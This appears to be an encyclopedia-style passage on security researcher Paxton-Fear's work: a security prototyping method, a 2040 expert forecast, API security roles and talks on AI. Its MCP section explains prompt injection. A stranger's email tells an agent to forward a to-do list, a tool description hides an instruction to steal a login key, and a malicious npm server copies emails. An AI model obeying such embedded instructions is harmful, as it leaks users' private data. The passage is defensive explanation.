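Their method starts with a "vertical" prototype. Developers take one feature and build it through every layer, from the screen to the database, instead of building every screen of the application first. They alternate between building and attacking. For example, after adding a check on who may see a record, they try to get around it. They assume the application will be attacked, and they meet the client regularly, record decisions in writing and repeat the cycle. The client receives working code and a document listing security advice for the full product.

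The 2021 draft describes two trials. Digital Oracles wanted a website to connect start-ups with experts and investors, and Pure O2 wanted a system to monitor patients and alert carers to danger. The Digital Oracles trial produced eight findings, all of which recur among the eleven for Pure O2. They include advice to use a code scanner and keep error messages vague, and a warning that buying in a login service does not remove the need to check access to each object. Many of Paxton-Fear's bug bounty finds came from the same missing check.

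The three new findings concern the live alerts. One is about WebSockets, connections that stay open so that a server can send an alert immediately. Browsers' usual limits on which websites may contact a server do not apply to WebSockets, so the server has to check where each connection comes from. Another is that carelessly raising the limit on message size could let an attacker send huge messages that leave fewer connections for everyone else. A patient could die if an alert fails to arrive as a result.

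These warnings are useful, but they only weakly support the draft's claim that the trials "demonstrate the ability" of the method to discover product-specific requirements. Most of the advice would suit almost any web application, and a developer could probably have learned the rest from the alert software's documentation. The researchers also did not compare their prototypes with ordinary ones or test whether the finished products were safer. The published version, *Security-Focused Prototyping* (Attwood, Onumah and colleagues, 2022), is more cautious. In its abstract, the researchers mention only the patient-monitoring case and say that the method "has the potential" to help. A university record of the paper lists three citations.

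### Forecasts for 2040

Paxton-Fear also co-wrote *Interlinked Computing in 2040* (Weir, Dyson and colleagues, 2024), a five-author study of where computing might be by that year. The team used a version of the Delphi method, in which researchers interview experts separately, summarise their predictions and send the summary back for comment. They consulted 12 people, mostly futurists and technology executives, recruited by starting with the lead author's contacts. They chose five of the 36 resulting forecasts to discuss.

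All 12 experts agreed that competition between countries and between companies would lead developers to cut corners on AI safety, but they disagreed about the consequences. Two thought an incident causing a million deaths was a reasonable prospect by 2040. Others rejected this, though several of them expected smaller disasters. Weir and colleagues overstate the agreement in their conclusion, where they report 12 out of 12 for the forecast that cut corners "will have led to major disasters". Lancaster University's press summary, *Misinformation and irresponsible AI*, reports the two points separately. Eight of the ten experts with an opinion also expected AI-generated content to make it harder to tell truth from fiction.

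A partnership funded through GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, paid for the study. In her profile, Paxton-Fear says she secured UK government funding and led research at Manchester. She may partly mean this study, although Charles Weir of Lancaster University led it. One of the study's recommendations is for universities. All ten experts who gave a view supported degree courses that combine technical training with law, but the researchers do not say what such a course would teach.

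## API security jobs, conference talks and views on AI, 2023 to 2026

Paxton-Fear was still lecturing when she joined Traceable in October 2023. Traceable sells software that finds an organisation's APIs, monitors the requests they receive and blocks attacks. She started as a technical marketing manager, and the speaker page for Black Hat's August 2024 conference in Las Vegas lists her as both that and an "API hacker". In November 2024 she became a principal security researcher and helped lead ASPEN, Traceable's research team. Early in 2025 Traceable merged with Harness, which sells tools for building and releasing software. These dates come from her profile, which lists Harness as her employer from March. She stayed in the same field, and SecureWorld, which runs security conferences, lists her as a research engineer at "Traceable by Harness".

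In July 2025 she moved to Semgrep as a staff security advocate. Semgrep's software scans source code for vulnerabilities, passwords left in the code and dangerous third-party packages. In her biography for the GOTO software conferences, she describes herself as "a key technical partner for our sales and marketing team" who works directly with prospective customers. Over her career she has also given product demonstrations and written sales material. She says her goal is always "vendor neutral advice", and she may well achieve it, but her public claims are sometimes close to what her employer sells. In a conference announcement on 22 July, Semgrep (2026) still listed her as a security advocate and said she had about 100,000 YouTube subscribers.

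### APIs as ordinary applications

Her main argument about APIs is that they are nothing special. On DNSFilter's podcast, she said that organisations check their other applications closely but forget the API, or trust that nobody will find it. When she suggested that Semgrep publish articles on API security, a colleague objected that Semgrep was not an API security company. She asked him whether its product stopped working when the code contained an API.

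The argument fits the flaws she finds. If a shop forgets to check who owns an order, the mistake is the same whether the order appears on a web page or in an API response. The argument also suits Semgrep, whose scanner treats an API like any other code, but Traceable's business depends on the opposite view, that APIs need their own product.

Traceable's side has some merit. Suppose a company releases a new version of its phone app with a new API, and leaves the old API running for customers who haven't updated. A developer adds a missing ownership check, but only to the new API. An attacker who changes "v2" to "v1" in the address can still read other people's orders. A security team that has forgotten the old API won't think to scan its code, but software that monitors traffic could show that it is still answering requests. An API may be an ordinary application and still be unusually easy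 to lose track of, because it has no screen for anyone to notice.

### A to-do list and an AI agent

Paxton-Fear applies the same argument to AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by calling other software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, is a standard way of offering an agent a list of functions it can call. Her example is a to-do list:

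1. She tells her agent about an MCP server for the to-do app. The server is a small program that sits between the agent and the app.
2. The server sends the agent a list of "tools", each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. One tool might fetch tasks, and another might add a deadline.
3. She asks what she has to do tomorrow. The AI model receives her question together with the list of tools.
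4. The model picks the tool that fetches tasks, and the agent sends the server the tool's name and tomorrow's date.
5. The server gets the tasks from the app and returns them, and the model writes an answer.

Her own to-do app has no API, but it accepts links that open the app and give it a command. Her MCP server turns the agent's requests into those links. Users often write MCP servers themselves because the company behind an app hasn't made one.

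Paxton-Fear calls MCP "what the AI bros have renamed APIs to". MCP does fit the usual definition of an API, since one program sends requests to another. She thinks the new name will lead people to once again treat an ordinary application as something unique and neglect to secure it.

On the podcast she also mocks the popular comparison of MCP with a USB-C cable, which lets any device plug into any other. A few weeks earlier, *MCP* (2025), an article on the blog of her employer, Semgrep, had described MCP as "less like a rigid API and more like USB C for LLMs" (large language models). Plushcap's *MCP*, an entry in a catalogue of company blogs, names her as the article's author. However, the article summarises a Semgrep webinar that she gave in August with Drew Dennison, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, so the comparison may have been his.

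### One extra line in an email package

The podcast was recorded within days of the first report of a malicious MCP server in real use. ActiveCampaign, which owns the email-sending service Postmark, had put an MCP server for it on the code-sharing site GitHub. Someone copied the code and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages. According to The Hacker News (2025), version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added the attacker as a hidden recipient (BCC) of every email that an AI agent sent through the server. The security company Koi reported this on 25 September, and the developer then deleted the package.

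iTnews' *First malicious MCP server for AI found* gives Koi's figures of 1,500 downloads a week and an estimated 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. In Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025), which Plushcap also credits to Paxton-Fear, she warns that the attacker could have intercepted password resets. That would have required an agent to send them through the fake server. In most companies the website sends its reset emails to Postmark directly, so they would never have passed through it.

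ActiveCampaign said that the attacker built trust over 15 harmless versions, and Paxton-Fear gives a similar account. By iTnews' dates, however, the first version appeared on 15 September, so the attacker released all 15 in only two days. A company that waited two weeks before installing any new release would not have run the malicious one.

Koi blamed the MCP model as a whole. Paxton-Fear replied in the Semgrep article that MCP "isn't insecure by design - it's simple by design". This case supports her, because it was an old kind of attack on developers who install code from strangers, and the attacker could have hidden the same line in any package that sends email.

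Asked on the podcast how people can protect themselves, she said "you kind of can't". She reads the code of each server before using it, which is practical for her because she used to be a developer and the programs are short. This protects her only if she also reads every update. Anyone who checked version 1.0.15 of the Postmark package would have found nothing wrong, and an automatic update could then have added the extra line.

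She also suggests that companies publish official MCP servers so that customers don't have to rely on strangers' code. Postmark already had one on GitHub, and her article notes that using it would have been enough to avoid the attack. But the official code was missing from npm, where many developers look first, and the attacker published a fake version there. Companies should therefore go slightly further than she suggests and publish the server wherever their customers will go to install it.

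npm had suffered larger attacks that same month, including one that began when a package maintainer fell for a phishing email. Paxton-Fear praised the volunteers who noticed that attack within about an hour and had the packages removed within two or three. She declined to tell npm how to run its security. Companies that worry about such attacks, she said, should "stop giving money to whatever vendor you're paying" and support the open-source projects they use. Semgrep is a vendor of exactly this kind of protection, so here at least she was not repeating a sales pitch. Her argument is better for unpaid package authors than for npm itself, which belongs to GitHub and therefore to Microsoft.

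### When the data gives orders

On the podcast she said that MCP servers are "vulnerable to all the same" flaws as other applications. The Semgrep article gives the example of a company's server that lets an AI model read the files in one project folder. If someone requests a file whose address begins with "../", which means "go up one folder", a server that doesn't check the address returns a file from outside the project. Hackers have used this trick on websites for decades, and the same check stops it on MCP servers. She expects access control to be the main long-term problem with MCP servers, as it has been with APIs.

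Other risks arise because an agent's model selects API calls based on text, some of which may come from an attacker, whereas in an ordinary app a programmer decides in advance when to call the API. Paxton-Fear had recently connected her agent to her to-do list and email. Suppose such an agent can also send messages, and a stranger emails her a note telling it to forward the to-do list to him. When the agent processes her inbox, the model receives the note in the same stream of text as her own requests and may follow it. If it does, it calls one tool to fetch the list and another to send it. Every access check passes because she has authorised the agent to use both tools.

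One line of code fixes the shop that shows Bob's order to Alice, but no comparable fix exists for the email. A developer can protect a database by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command. But an AI model gets everything as "one big string", as the Semgrep article explains.

The attack can also be in a tool's description. In another of the article's examples, a server offers a weather tool whose description includes a hidden instruction to steal the user's private login key. The model reads the description when the user connects the server, so it may read the hidden instruction even if nobody asks about the weather. Paxton-Fear said on the podcast that MCP works with function names and not natural language, which is roughly true of the requests but leaves out the tool descriptions.

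In *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security, Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) add a risk that needs no attacker. They argue that once a model can act, there is no longer a boundary between its factual errors and security breaches. If a chatbot wrongly classes a task as finished, it only writes a false sentence, but an agent with a delete tool may delete the task.

Calling MCP an API is useful advice for people who build servers, because they can run the tests they already know, but it is incomplete for people who connect agents to their accounts. Paxton-Fear came close to conceding this on the podcast, when she warned that agents often read public lists of MCP servers and that an attacker could persuade an agent to choose a malicious one. She compared this to social engineering, in which attackers manipulate people into giving up secrets. She gave no example, and in the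 Postmark case developers, not agents, had chosen the package.

The Semgrep article recommends that companies approve MCP servers individually and run them with as few permissions as possible. It also suggests a program from the security firm Trail of Bits that records each tool's description on first use and blocks later changes. This would not catch a hostile email or a description that was malicious from the start. Limiting permissions protects against more, since an agent that can't send messages can't email anything to a stranger, but it also makes the agent less useful. The article advises against banning MCP and calls using it for security "the most powerful approach", with Semgrep's own MCP server as the example.

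She returned to the subject in February 2026 in Semgrep's *Security Rulez*, a webinar with Richard Bird, the security chief of Singulr AI. It was about Clawdbot, also known as Moltbot, an agent that people connect to their accounts and instruct through a messaging app. According to the announcement, a stranger might get someone's social security number just by asking for it in a tweet.

### On stage

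As her jobs changed, her talks moved from APIs towards AI. Her 2024 talk on API hacking partly covered AI targets, and in 2025 she spoke about AI agents at the YOW! software conferences in three Australian cities. YOW!'s speaker page used an old biography that still described her as a "PhD Student" and a lecturer. In 2026 she spoke at 4YFN, a start-up event in Barcelona, where her biography described her work with Semgrep's customers. The table lists her other main sessions, mostly from Semgrep's programmes for March and August 2026.

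| Date | Event | Session | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | YOW! Sydney, Brisbane and Melbourne | *AI Agents Gone Rogue?* | Building, attacking and defending applications that use AI |
| 22 March 2026 | BSidesSF, San Francisco | *AI Huh? What Is Good For?* | Open discussion for critics of AI |
| 24 March 2026 | RSA Conference, San Francisco | *No Security, Just Vibes* | Repairing vulnerabilities in AI-written apps |
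| 25 March 2026 | RSA Conference | *RSA Robs a Bank* | A two-hour game about planning and stopping a robbery |
| 26 March 2026 | Semgrep workshop, San Francisco | *Vibe Coding and AI Security Primer* | Setting up AI-assisted coding with security checks |
| 5 August 2026 | Black Hat, Las Vegas | *Overcoming the Fear of Security Risk with AI-Assisted Development* | Introducing AI coding tools at companies |
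| 8 August 2026 | DEF CON, Las Vegas | *Slop Spotting* | Filtering out worthless AI-written bug reports |
| 8 August 2026 | DEF CON | *Beyond Your Bookshelf* | Hacking e-readers such as the Kindle |

The 2026 Black Hat session was at Semgrep's stand in the exhibition hall, where she was also due to chair a panel of three colleagues. In the bank robbery game, which was for non-technical staff, one side tries to get away with the cash while the other follows the clues.

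### From "very anti-AI" to regular use

Paxton-Fear told Bugcrowd that she had been "very anti-AI", despite a doctorate in the subject, until Google's Gemini changed her mind. She now uses AI much more and recommends it to people who can't program as a way of understanding why software works as it does. She is still not an enthusiast. The abstract in Semgrep's *BSides SF* for her discussion session, which is partly a joke, opens with the complaint that AI is "killing the planet, rotting your brain", and invites people to come and moan. Four days after the session, she was due to help teach the workshop on coding with AI.

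She is more worried about developers who use AI to write code. She told Bugcrowd this is because AI models have a long history of insecure code to learn from, and because someone using AI in an unfamiliar programming language will not know its pitfalls. Python, for example, has a common way of saving data called pickle, and loading a pickle file from a stranger can run any command the stranger has put in it. A developer used to harmless data formats could approve AI-written code that loads such files without questioning it.

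The first reason is weaker now that AI companies have trained models to test and correct code, not just imitate it. The second has held up better, because a developer who doesn't know the language can ask another model to review the code but will struggle to tell whether the review is right.

Her RSA session *No Security, Just Vibes* extended this concern to people who have never programmed. In "vibe coding", a person describes an app in a chat box and an AI tool writes it. According to the abstract, these tools can fix an error in seconds from its message, but are not as good at security problems. One likely reason is that many security flaws, like the shop's missing check, produce no error message for the tool to work from. The proposed solution was for the vibe coder, a hacker and an AI agent to work together before the app's launch. The hacker would supply the security knowledge, although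 the session's subtitle describes fixes "Without Security Knowledge".

### AI-written bug reports

*Slop Spotting*, with her Semgrep colleague Max vonBlankenburg, was about AI's effect on bug bounties. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed their bounty programme in January 2026 because they were receiving so many worthless AI-written reports. They had already tried asking people to declare their use of AI, banning offenders and shaming them publicly. According to Semgrep's announcement, seven reports arrived in sixteen hours, and none were valid.

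Paxton-Fear had worked at Bugcrowd checking bug reports, and the two speakers proposed a quick first test for them. The person checking a report turns its claim into a rule for a code scanner and runs the rule on the program. They argue that the rule should find the vulnerability if it is real and the report describes it well, while a false report gets "a fast no". The test should work well on reports that describe code the program doesn't contain. A match is weaker evidence, because the suspicious code may be harmless in context.

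The test is also weakest on the flaws she knows best, broken authorisation and logic flaws, which earn some of the largest bounties. Semgrep itself warned in *RSAC 2026 Technical Workshops* that traditional scanning alone struggles to find them. For example, a report that one user can open another user's order may be true even if nobody can write a rule that finds the missing check.
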